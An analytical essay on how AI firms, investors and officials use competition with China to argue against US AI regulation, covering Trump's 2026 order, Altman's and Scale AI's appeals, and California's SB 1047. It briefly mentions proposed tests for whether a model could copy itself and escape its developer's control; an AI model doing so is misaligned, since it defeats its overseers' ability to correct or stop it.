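# The race with China as an argument against AI regulation in US industry lobbying

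## The argument, the people who make it and the rules it is aimed at

The China argument is that China will build advanced artificial intelligence whatever the United States does, so US rules must not slow US firms. AI companies, their investors and their trade associations have made it to Congress, the White House and state governments. They have used it against safety testing, copyright limits, state AI laws and restrictions on chip sales. Politicians of both parties repeat parts of it.

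President Trump gave a short version of the argument on May 21, 2026. He had planned to sign an executive order that afternoon creating a voluntary process for developers to show the government their frontier models, the most capable at the time, up to 90 days before release. The order dealt with AI and cybersecurity. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already on their flights. Trump told reporters that the order would get in the way of the American lead, saying "we're leading China, we're leading everybody".

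David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as the White House adviser on AI, had phoned Trump that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that Sacks passed on a fear held by some in the industry that voluntary review would become licensing, slow American development and give China the lead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models. According to PYMNTS, Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the order to be withdrawn.

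### Three premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does.
2. It would be seriously harmful if China led in AI.
3. The US rule in question would slow US firms enough to put their lead at risk.

The conclusion is that the United States should not adopt the rule, or should repeal it.

The strongest version of the argument starts from the premise that AI is dangerous. An American rule binds only firms within reach of American law. If Chinese developers reach the same capability anyway, the rule has only delayed the danger, and the United States then faces it with a smaller lead and less say over how the world uses the technology. On this reasoning, even someone who fears AI should oppose the rule. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made roughly this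 case in an essay the firm published in June 2023. He called AI "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code", wrote that stopping its spread would take totalitarian oppression, and named Chinese dominance as the "single greatest risk" of the technology. His remedy was for the West to build AI as hard as it could. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he proposed that large companies and startups should build aggressively without government interference and that open-source AI should spread without barriers.

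The first two premises are general claims about the world that stay the same from one dispute to the next, but the third has to be shown again for every rule and is easy to leave unstated. The law firm Jones Walker identified it in Trump's remark as an underlying assumption that governance "can itself become a competitive disadvantage".

The size of the delay also matters. A fixed wait before each release pushes back a firm's public release dates by the length of the wait, and the delay does not grow as long as work on the next model continues in the meantime. A rule that slowed research itself by 10 percent would set a firm back about two and a half months over two years, and the delay would keep growing after that. Whether either delay endangers the US lead over China depends on how long that lead is.

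The argument also depends on whether China's pace is independent of America's. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model, lets a follower gain from the leader's progress. If Chinese developers rely on it heavily, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. The first premise therefore has to be that China will get there about as soon even if American firms slow down, not just that it will get there some day.

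The first premise, that somebody will build the technology regardless, makes this an inevitability argument. A listener who accepts it stops asking whether the technology should be built, and how fast, and asks instead who will build it first. A safety rule may be a good or bad answer to the original question, but it can only look like a handicap in a race. Semafor reported that Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said in 2025 that the United States has no choice about the race and that "We must win."

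Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he has two different conversations with the "exact same person" in Washington, according to *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023). In one, the American government dislikes the technology companies and wants to damage them. In the other, which begins when somebody brings up China, the same official wants American technology companies to succeed. This is an interested party's recollection and names no official or decision, so it is evidence that an investor found the China argument effective in conversation, but of little else.

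Critics object to the switch itself. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that governments can gain security through AI dominance by dismantling safety oversight. Abiri points out that policymakers elsewhere reason the same way, with the United States as the rival they fear. Another objection is that calling a race inevitable can help bring it about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Neither objection shows that the premises are false, but both show why the first premise needs to be supported by evidence about China and not just a speaker's confidence.

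### Who makes the argument, and what they sell

OpenAI sells access to its models, including those behind ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has made the argument in a newspaper op-ed. In March 2025 the company cited China when it asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws and copyright limits, as Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. OpenAI does not oppose every rule. It and Anthropic had both indicated support for the order that Trump postponed.

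Meta, which earns its money from advertising, has released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It therefore has a particular interest in preventing government restrictions on such releases. It also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements warn of an AI race with China.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that sell AI models but sells none itself. Andreessen ends his 2023 essay by writing that the firm is "thrilled to back as many of them as we can". A rule that raises costs for young AI companies lowers the value of the firm's investments.

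Scale AI prepares data for training AI systems and is also a defence contractor. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the argument, records a $249 million deal between the company and the Department of Defense in 2022. A contractor can use fear of China to argue that the government should buy more, which is a different request from asking it to regulate less.

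Nvidia designs the chips that developers use to train most large models, and China is a market for them. The company loses sales because of export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer.

Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, accepts the first two premises in some form but draws the opposite conclusion about chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter export controls and said of selling advanced chips to China, "It is mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios, *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025). Anthropic buys computing power and does not sell chips, so the controls mainly reduce other companies' revenue. Transformer is not a neutral source on this disagreement because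 its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, as Transformer discloses.

The trade groups speak for many firms. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has resisted stronger export controls. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the US Chamber of Commerce had used China as an argument against proposed laws before most of the public had heard of ChatGPT.

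In Congress, too, the premises do not always appear together. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, argues that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Lawfare quotes the two as a rare case of bipartisanship, but Schumer states only the second premise, which is compatible with strict rules, no rules or a large research budget.

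Speakers' commercial interests matter because they predict which conclusion each speaker will attach to the same two premises. Those interests do not make a claim false, and people who gain from an argument may well believe it.

### Where American AI rules come from

Congress has passed no general AI law. The largest fight in Congress over AI regulation is about preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Under floor preemption, a milder form, Congress sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. A moratorium would go further by banning states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, with or without a federal standard to replace them.

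The president acts faster, through executive orders. These direct federal agencies but cannot create new duties for private firms without authority from a statute. The next president can revoke them, as Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The administration also published a policy statement, the AI Action Plan, in July 2025 after inviting public comments. Some oversight is voluntary, such as the Commerce Department's agreements with frontier developers to test models before release.

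State legislatures have filled much of the gap, and Wu (2025) describes the states as leading on AI regulation while the federal government plays a limited role. In March 2025 the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 741 pending state AI bills, on subjects from frontier safety to algorithmic discrimination. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But a December 2025 executive order allowed the attorney general to sue states whose laws depart from a "minimally burdensome" national policy, or to withhold funds from them, according to *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025).

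Courts interpret existing law, and they are deciding whether training a model on copyrighted works counts as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. They also hear challenges to state laws, such as the suit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, in which the Justice Department intervened. The Commerce Department decides through export licensing which chips may go to which countries, and it can change its policy without a vote in Congress.

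These differences affect what an argument can achieve. One phone call can stop an executive order, but a federal statute needs majorities in both chambers of Congress. A company that wants a judge to weigh competition with China has to show why that competition matters under a legal test.

### Before 2023

The argument predates the AI products it is now used to defend. In April 2018, when Zuckerberg testified to Congress after a data leak at Facebook, a photographer captured the notes prepared for the hearing. *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (Bloomberg Law, 2018) reports that they included a reply to any proposal to split up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg also told Congress that requiring consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large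 technology companies, traces the same reasoning through the next few years. In 2021 CCIA published a white paper presenting a set of House antitrust bills as threats to national security, and in 2022 a vice president of the Chamber of Commerce cited the "global race with China" against a federal privacy bill.

Biden's July 2021 order on competition went against this argument, stating that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home and not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". China, meanwhile, was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that it leaves its companies alone.

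A second version of the argument concerns national security. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks. One official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. The most influential document came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that opens its 2021 final report, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China.

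They asked for money and people: $40 billion for federal AI research, perhaps $35 billion for domestic chipmaking, a new academy to train technologists for government, and easier immigration for skilled workers. They did not ask in the letter for companies to be exempted from rules. They called for standards that protect privacy and worried that only a few big companies would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs. Zuckerberg had already used rivalry with China as an argument against regulation in 2018, but the commission's letter shows that it is possible to argue for winning the race without opposing regulation. Schmidt's privately funded successor to the commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project, moved closer to opposing regulation in 2022, when it recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance".

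### Three tests of influence

Companies ask for so many things that some of their requests will match government actions by chance. Three tests help to judge whether the argument contributed to an outcome.

A match between a firm's request and the policy outcome is stronger evidence of influence when the request was specific and officials had not already announced the same plan. A firm that asks for what a president has already promised will look influential even if its lobbying had no effect.

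Official texts that repeat the argument can be evidence that it influenced policy. General talk of American leadership is weak evidence, since almost every federal AI document contains some. A bill, order or veto message that gives competition with China as the reason for dropping a rule is much stronger evidence, though officials can borrow that reason to justify a decision they have already made.

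Ideology, party politics, constitutional limits, ordinary complaints about cost and disputes between agencies over jurisdiction are rival explanations, since any of them can end a rule without the China argument.

Sacks got the May 2026 executive order on AI postponed, but Trump signed it twelve days later, on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main concession was a shorter period of early government access. It fell from up to 90 days to up to 30, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The scheme remained voluntary, as in the draft.

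On the second test, Trump's spoken explanation in May comes close to stating the third premise. The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never mentions China. It refers to "global AI dominance" and to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but the second phrase was already in the leaked draft, so the phone calls cannot be why it is there.

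There are several possible explanations besides the race with China. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks also feared that a later administration would make the review mandatory, an objection that does not depend on China. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who would run the tests. Semafor's sources credited the lobbying's success to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who were already inclined to agree with the lobbyists.

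## Public appeals by Sam Altman and Scale AI, 2024 and 2025

In a July 2024 newspaper op-ed, Sam Altman used rivalry with China mostly to ask for government help rather than fewer rules. Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, did the same in an open letter to President Trump in January 2025. Both relied on the first two premises of the China argument and made little use of the third.

### Altman's two futures

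In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the Washington Post on July 25, 2024, Altman described a choice between two futures, with "no third option". Either the United States and its allies would build AI that spreads its benefits and opens access to it, or governments or movements that "don't share our values" would use AI to entrench their own power.

Altman's evidence about Russia and China mostly concerned their ambitions. He cited Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever comes first in AI will rule the world and China's goal of leading the field by 2030, but gave no evidence of how good either country's models were. He wrote that the United States was ahead, but that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it.

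Altman spent more effort on the second premise. If authoritarian governments took the lead, he wrote, they would keep the scientific and medical benefits to themselves, force American companies to share user data, and develop new ways of spying and new cyberweapons. He did not argue for the third premise or blame any American rule for slowing anyone down.

The first of Altman's four requests concerned security. He wanted AI firms to work with the government to stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. This request fits poorly with the first premise, because theft, like distillation, would make China's progress depend partly on America's.

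The largest request was for infrastructure. Altman wanted policymakers to work with companies to build "significantly larger quantities" of data centres and power plants, and to invest in training AI researchers and engineers. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he also called on state governments to do more about power, water and manufacturing.

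Altman wanted a "commercial diplomacy policy" under which the US government would clarify its export controls and foreign investment rules and decide which chips, training data and code could be kept in data centres abroad. He also wanted developers in partner countries to have easy access to open-source models.

Altman's last request was for new ways to set international norms. He named two models, the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. He also suggested linking the national AI safety institutes and creating a fund to help countries that accepted "democratic AI protocols" buy computing power. He wrote that this work would require engaging with China.

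None of this would repeal a rule, and the trade policy would create new ones. Still, GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detected a "general undertone" that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman came closest to saying so when he credited the American lead to a political system that has "empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs and academics". The stronger evidence for GZERO's reading is that Altman did not mention the licensing agency he had recommended to the Senate fourteen months earlier.

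### The licensing proposal of 2023

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, submitted to a Judiciary subcommittee, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Developers would test those models internally and externally before release and publish the results.

At the Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Altman wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, independent audits, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Asked where the threshold might lie, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He wanted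 lighter treatment for startups, researchers and open-source developers working on less capable models.

When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong in designing the agency, Altman first mentioned slowing American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress". He then warned against burdens that OpenAI could carry but a smaller company could not. So Altman already had the third premise in mind in 2023, but he still wanted the licence and treated the premise as a reason to design it carefully.

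Altman had used similar language in 2023, when he told senators that AI needed "democratic values" and that American leadership was therefore critical. He then called for a federal regulator alongside that leadership, whereas in the 2024 op-ed he called for a building programme.

The omission does not prove that he had changed his mind. The op-ed was about foreign rivals, and it kept his idea of an international agency. There were also reasons to drop licensing that were unrelated to China. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that the proposal was not ready. At the hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules shut out small competitors and protect large ones. If Marcus was right, licensing might have benefited OpenAI commercially, so Altman's support for it is not clear evidence that he was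 speaking against his company's interest. His position has continued to change. By mid-2026, he was talking with the White House about tools to "pace" AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

### Scale AI and the "AI war"

Wang was talking about an AI war well before Trump's second term. In 2023 he testified at a House hearing on AI in warfare. *Man and Machine*, the House Armed Services Committee's official record of the hearing, includes his essay "The AI War and How to Win It" and an essay by Marc Andreessen from the same year. Lawmakers at the hearing were already largely persuaded. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said in opening remarks published by WisPolitics that if the Chinese Communist Party won in AI, it would probably use the technology to perfect "a repressive totalitarian surveillance state".

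Wang, Scale AI's CEO, attended Trump's inauguration as a guest. The next day, January 21, 2025, he took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." He told Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, that the incoming officials were listening, and said of his aims, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

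The advertisement pointed readers to a letter on Scale AI's website. In it, Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and that China's government spent about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use. Four of his five recommendations concerned something that Scale sold or relied on.

| Wang's recommendation | Related part of Scale's business |
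|---|---|
| Outspend China on AI, and divide the money as industry does: 60% on computing power, 30% on data, 10% on algorithms | Scale sells training data |
| Create a task force to review regulations that affect the AI workforce | Scale pays hundreds of thousands of people to produce and label data |
| Make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, including its data | Scale labels data for the Pentagon |
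| Launch an energy plan in the first 100 days | No direct link, though Scale's customers need electricity |
| Regulate AI by sector and use, look for gaps in existing rules, and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop tests for frontier models | Scale has worked with the Pentagon on a framework for testing AI |

The spending recommendation shows how closely the public and commercial arguments could overlap. Wang said that the government put 90 percent of its AI investment into algorithms, a category that includes academic research, and the other 10 percent into computing power and data together. Raising data's share to 30 percent would therefore at least triple it. Wang cited no source for these percentages in the letter. It is also unclear why a government should copy industry's division of spending, since a common reason for public research funding is that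 companies do too little basic research on their own.

In the letter, Wang asked for tests of frontier models and wanted officials to find out where new regulations might be necessary, so he was not attacking safety rules. His request closest to deregulation was for a review of workforce regulations, which matters to Scale AI because it has so many contractors.

Wang gave more detail in his April 9 testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2025). He judged that China led on data, the United States led on computing power, and the two were level on algorithms. He said the country that wins on data "will almost certainly win the AI race". That is a strong claim from someone who sells data, and it is hard to reconcile with the weight he and Altman both gave to computing power. Wang also said that in 2018 Xi Jinping had declared China's plan to dominate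 AI by 2030, but his footnote cites a Chinese government plan dated 2017.

Wang asked Congress for a National AI Data Reserve to hold data from across the government, for incentives such as tax credits to produce more of it, and for a law requiring every agency to start a major programme using AI agents within a year. He also asked for a single federal standard, because legislators had introduced more than 700 state AI bills in 2024 with inconsistent definitions. This last request came close to asking for relief from rules, but his specific complaint was about inconsistency, and he did not estimate how much the state bills would delay American firms.

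### Scale's contracts and Wang's move to Meta

Wang was urging the government to buy services that Scale already sold it. In an earlier statement posted on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, he noted that the Biden administration had called data a critical asset and that Scale labelled datasets for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The company spent $860,000 on lobbying in 2024, mainly on the annual defence bill, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile of a former Scale executive.

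Six weeks after the advertisement, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Scale had won the main contract for Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to use AI agents in military planning. The project's origins were earlier than this timing might suggest. In CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Wang said that it grew partly out of war-gaming research Scale had done at the think tank. He also said that some employees had left and some investors had been sceptical when Scale first took on defence work. If so, his interest in national security began before military contracts became fashionable.

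In June 2025 Wang left for Meta, which invested $14.3 billion in Scale and put him in its "superintelligence" group. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) puts his share of the deal at more than $5 billion. The move took him from running a supplier to frontier model developers to working for one of those developers.

Scale signed its largest Pentagon agreement in September 2025, after he had left. It was initially worth up to $100 million, and the Pentagon raised the limit to $500 million in May 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026). Military units can order from Scale under the agreement without a new competition. The limit is a maximum, however, not the amount spent. In July 2026 the Revolving Door Project counted seven Defense Department contracts for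 Scale in Trump's second term, worth $12.3 million in total.

In September 2025, eight months after the advertisement, Scale lost a bid for a seven-year data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million to a smaller rival, Enabled Intelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025). Wang's campaign may have helped persuade officials to buy more data labelling, but it did not guarantee that they would buy it from Scale.

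### Which requests succeeded

Both men seemed to get what they wanted on data centres at once. On the day the advertisement appeared, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House as the president announced Stargate, a project to build data centres for AI. OpenAI, Oracle and investors from Japan and the United Arab Emirates planned to start with $100 billion, according to Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025). Trump explained that he wanted to keep the technology in the country and said that "China is a competitor, and others are competitors", according to the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents.

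But OpenAI had been planning something similar before Altman wrote the op-ed. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the technology news site The Information reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data-centre project with a supercomputer called Stargate. The money announced in 2025 was private, and investors who expect demand for AI have a reason to build data centres whether or not China is a rival. Testifying for the consumer group Public Citizen, Slocum noted in *Congressional Testimony On Artificial Intelligence Data Center Energy Needs* that American companies already dominated AI development and hosted its infrastructure at home.

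OpenAI used China to argue for AI investment in the United States. The Washington Free Beacon's *Trump Announces $500 Billion in AI Infrastructure Investment* quotes a January 2025 white paper in which the company estimated that $175 billion in global funds was awaiting investment in AI projects. OpenAI wrote that if the United States failed to attract the money, it would "flow to China-backed projects". Some of it might, but investors could also put the money into projects in Europe or the Gulf, or outside AI.

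Companies depend more on the government for permits and electricity. At the Stargate event Trump promised emergency declarations that would let data-centre owners generate their own power. Altman and Wang had requested this kind of help, but that is weak evidence that they influenced him, because he was already moving in that direction. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI* (2025) describes him connecting AI to his existing energy orders, and Wang had asked in his letter for a plan from a National Energy Council that, as he noted, the administration had just created.

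The argument about the race with China is also compatible with different energy policies. Turk (2025), who had been deputy energy secretary under Biden, told Congress in *Testimony of David M. Turk* that the United States must not lose the AI race and so should not rule out any tool that could bring new power online quickly. A Republican who prefers gas and a Democrat who prefers solar can both accept this argument without changing their position.

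Federal adoption of AI also grew quickly. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster government adoption and fewer permitting barriers for data centres. Trump signed orders on AI at an event called "Winning the AI Race" (Goldman, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*). The name suggests that officials had come to see the problem as a race, though it does not show who persuaded them.

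Personal connections are another explanation. Michael Kratsios, who co-wrote the plan as the White House science adviser, had been managing director of Scale. But he had promoted federal use of AI and light regulation as chief technology officer in Trump's first term, before he joined the company. He may have brought those views to Scale and then back to the White House.

In November 2025 Kratsios helped launch the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department and the national laboratories feed their datasets into AI models to speed up scientific discovery. It is the closest match to Wang's National AI Data Reserve but much narrower, because Wang wanted data from the whole government and also had military and administrative uses in mind.

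Military spending is the best evidence for the China argument's influence. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value of federal AI contracts, or $90.7 billion, about seventeen times the 2024 figure. Fear of a Chinese military advantage fits this pattern better than a desire mainly to save money on administration, which should have given civilian agencies a larger share. The evidence is only suggestive, since the Pentagon generally buys more than other departments and had its own reasons to want AI. The small civilian share also means that Wang's call for adoption across the whole government had much less effect outside defence.

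None of these measures created the kind of international body that Altman had proposed. Wang did not share that part of the agenda. He asked Congress to keep China out of the network of AI safety institutes, which Altman had suggested as a starting point for global norms.

Companies had commercial reasons to build the data centres and probably would have done so without the China argument. The argument may have sped up the government's help with energy, and the case that it mattered is strongest for military adoption.

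### "Democratic" and "authoritarian" AI

Some readers, including the lawyer Ralph Losey (2024) in *The Future of AI*, accepted Altman's two futures and agreed that the world stood at a crossroads. But there are other possible outcomes. Several countries could have powerful AI without any of them dominating, or the American and Chinese governments could agree on common limits. Altman's own fourth request, for norms worked out in dialogue with China, is hard to reconcile with his claim that no third option exists.

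The best reply is that an agreement also depends on China, while the United States can strengthen its own position in case negotiations begin, as all of Altman's other requests would do. This is a good defence of the requests, but it does not justify the sentence about a third option, because building up strength in order to negotiate is different from trying to win outright.

The word "democratic" is also open to criticism. Stargate's backers included investors from the United Arab Emirates, and a month after the "AI war" advertisement Scale announced a deal with the government of Qatar, according to Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025). Both countries are monarchies, so in practice the "democratic" side seems to have included any government willing to work with American companies.

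Ordinary Americans may not have much control over the technology either. Altman hopes that society as a whole will decide what AI should do, but The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* considers it more likely that politicians will impose changes from above while companies gradually build AI into the economy. The free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* counts 13 uses of "democratic" in an OpenAI report and argues that the friendly tone hides how governments really work, through shifting coalitions that compel people to obey. In February 2026, Altman himself warned that concentrating advanced AI in a single company or nation could create long-term global risks (Business Today, 2026), a different emphasis from that of an op-ed about keeping an American lead.

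Supporters can reply that the distinction matters even if AI companies are not democracies themselves, because American firms are accountable to courts, elected legislatures and a free press, while Chinese firms are accountable to the Communist Party. Senator Chris Coons told the 2023 hearing that China was insisting that its AI reinforce the party's core values. Wang said that every Chinese AI company he visited in 2018 was working on facial recognition and surveillance. These are reasons to take the second premise seriously, even for someone who distrusts OpenAI. But this defence is only as strong as the control American institutions have over American developers. Anyone who relies on it therefore has a reason to want enforceable rules, such as the licence Altman recommended in 2023, provided that they do not cause the United States to lose its lead.

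## California's SB 1047 and the state safety laws that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have set binding safety rules for frontier models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29. Opponents of the bill used the China argument, but mostly in a sentence or two within letters about other issues, and Newsom did not mention China in explaining the veto. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act.

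### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the cost thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

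Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protection against hackers, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety plan. The plan had to include tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes a model carried out with little human oversight. The developer would have published a redacted version of the plan and shown the full version to the state attorney general on request.

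The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and started planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

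SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, a duty the attorney general could have enforced in court, but it would not have made them automatically liable for whatever their models did. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost just over $100 million to train, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

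SB 1047 set no fixed waiting period and required no licence, so it was milder in that respect than what Altman had recommended to the Senate in 2023. Any delay would have come from testing and audits, caution about lawsuits, or a finding that a model was too dangerous to release.

### Andreessen's essay of 2023

The fullest statement of the China argument by an opponent of SB 1047 is Andreessen's 2023 essay for a16z, "Why AI Will Save the World", which predates the bill. In it, he dismissed fears that AI would kill everyone, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or worsen inequality. He accepted that bad people would use AI to do bad things, but thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with that. He then added "one final, and real" risk, that the Chinese Communist Party was developing AI too.

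Andreessen wrote that the Chinese Communist Party saw AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". He expected it to spread this use of AI abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. According to Mollman, he gave the example on Joe Rogan's podcast of Chinese security cameras that help foreign leaders control their own populations. He wanted the West to build AI rapidly, undeterred by "ungrounded panics", and modelled this on the strategy he said Ronald Reagan used to win the Cold War.

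Almost all of this supports the second premise, that Chinese leadership in AI would be harmful. Andreessen did not estimate how close Chinese developers were or show that any particular rule would let them catch up. The passage is also hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere in the essay that AI is "like air" and will be everywhere. If nobody can contain AI, it is hard to see how one country could dominate it. He could plausibly reply that basic AI will spread while the best models stay with a few leaders. But SB 1047 applied only to training runs costing more than $100 million, the part of AI least likely to spread everywhere.

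Reagan is also an awkward model for someone who opposes restrictions. He expanded the American military, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

### The campaign against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz, whose funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies at the time, was among the bill's most active opponents. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) describes Casado, a partner at the firm, as a particularly forceful voice among the venture capitalists who fought the bill. On August 2 the firm's chief legal officer sent Wiener a fourteen-page letter.

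Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the China argument briefly in the letter. It wrote that "Chinese companies, are rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models", citing a New York Times article as evidence, and that this was "the worst time" to add burdens. The firm returned to China once more, when it warned that developers might leave for "other states and countries". Its examples were companies moving to or building in Texas and North Carolina, and Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the European Union. None had moved to China. The firm also noted that the US government treats China as a "country of concern" in AI, which is a good reason to doubt that American developers would go there.

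The letter's seven headings covered start-ups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and open-source models. None concerned China. The firm also argued that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce and, as Andreessen had in 2023, that existing law already prohibited the harms in question.

Some of these complaints were reasonable when the firm made them, but the legislature amended the bill later that month. Andreessen Horowitz had objected that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, that executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, and that competitors could obtain confidential reports through public records requests. The final text set a $10 million minimum, dropped the perjury standard, and exempted safety plans and audit reports from public records disclosure. The firm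 had also compared the bill's thresholds to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now cover smartphones. The comparison does not fit the final bill, because a model that became cheap to train would have fallen below the cost threshold.

OpenAI (2024) sent its letter on August 21, after the amendments. It argued mainly that Washington should regulate frontier models because of their large implications for national security and competitiveness. It mentioned China once, writing that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage "against countries like China". It also warned that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI therefore used China to argue about who should regulate AI, and said it supported federal rules. But Congress had not passed any comparable rules, so rejecting the state bill meant having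 none for the time being.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is a little unfair, because OpenAI objected to state agencies overseeing risks from biological and nuclear weapons. But the company did not identify which of the bill's duties would slow its work, or by how much, and the third premise depends on that evidence.

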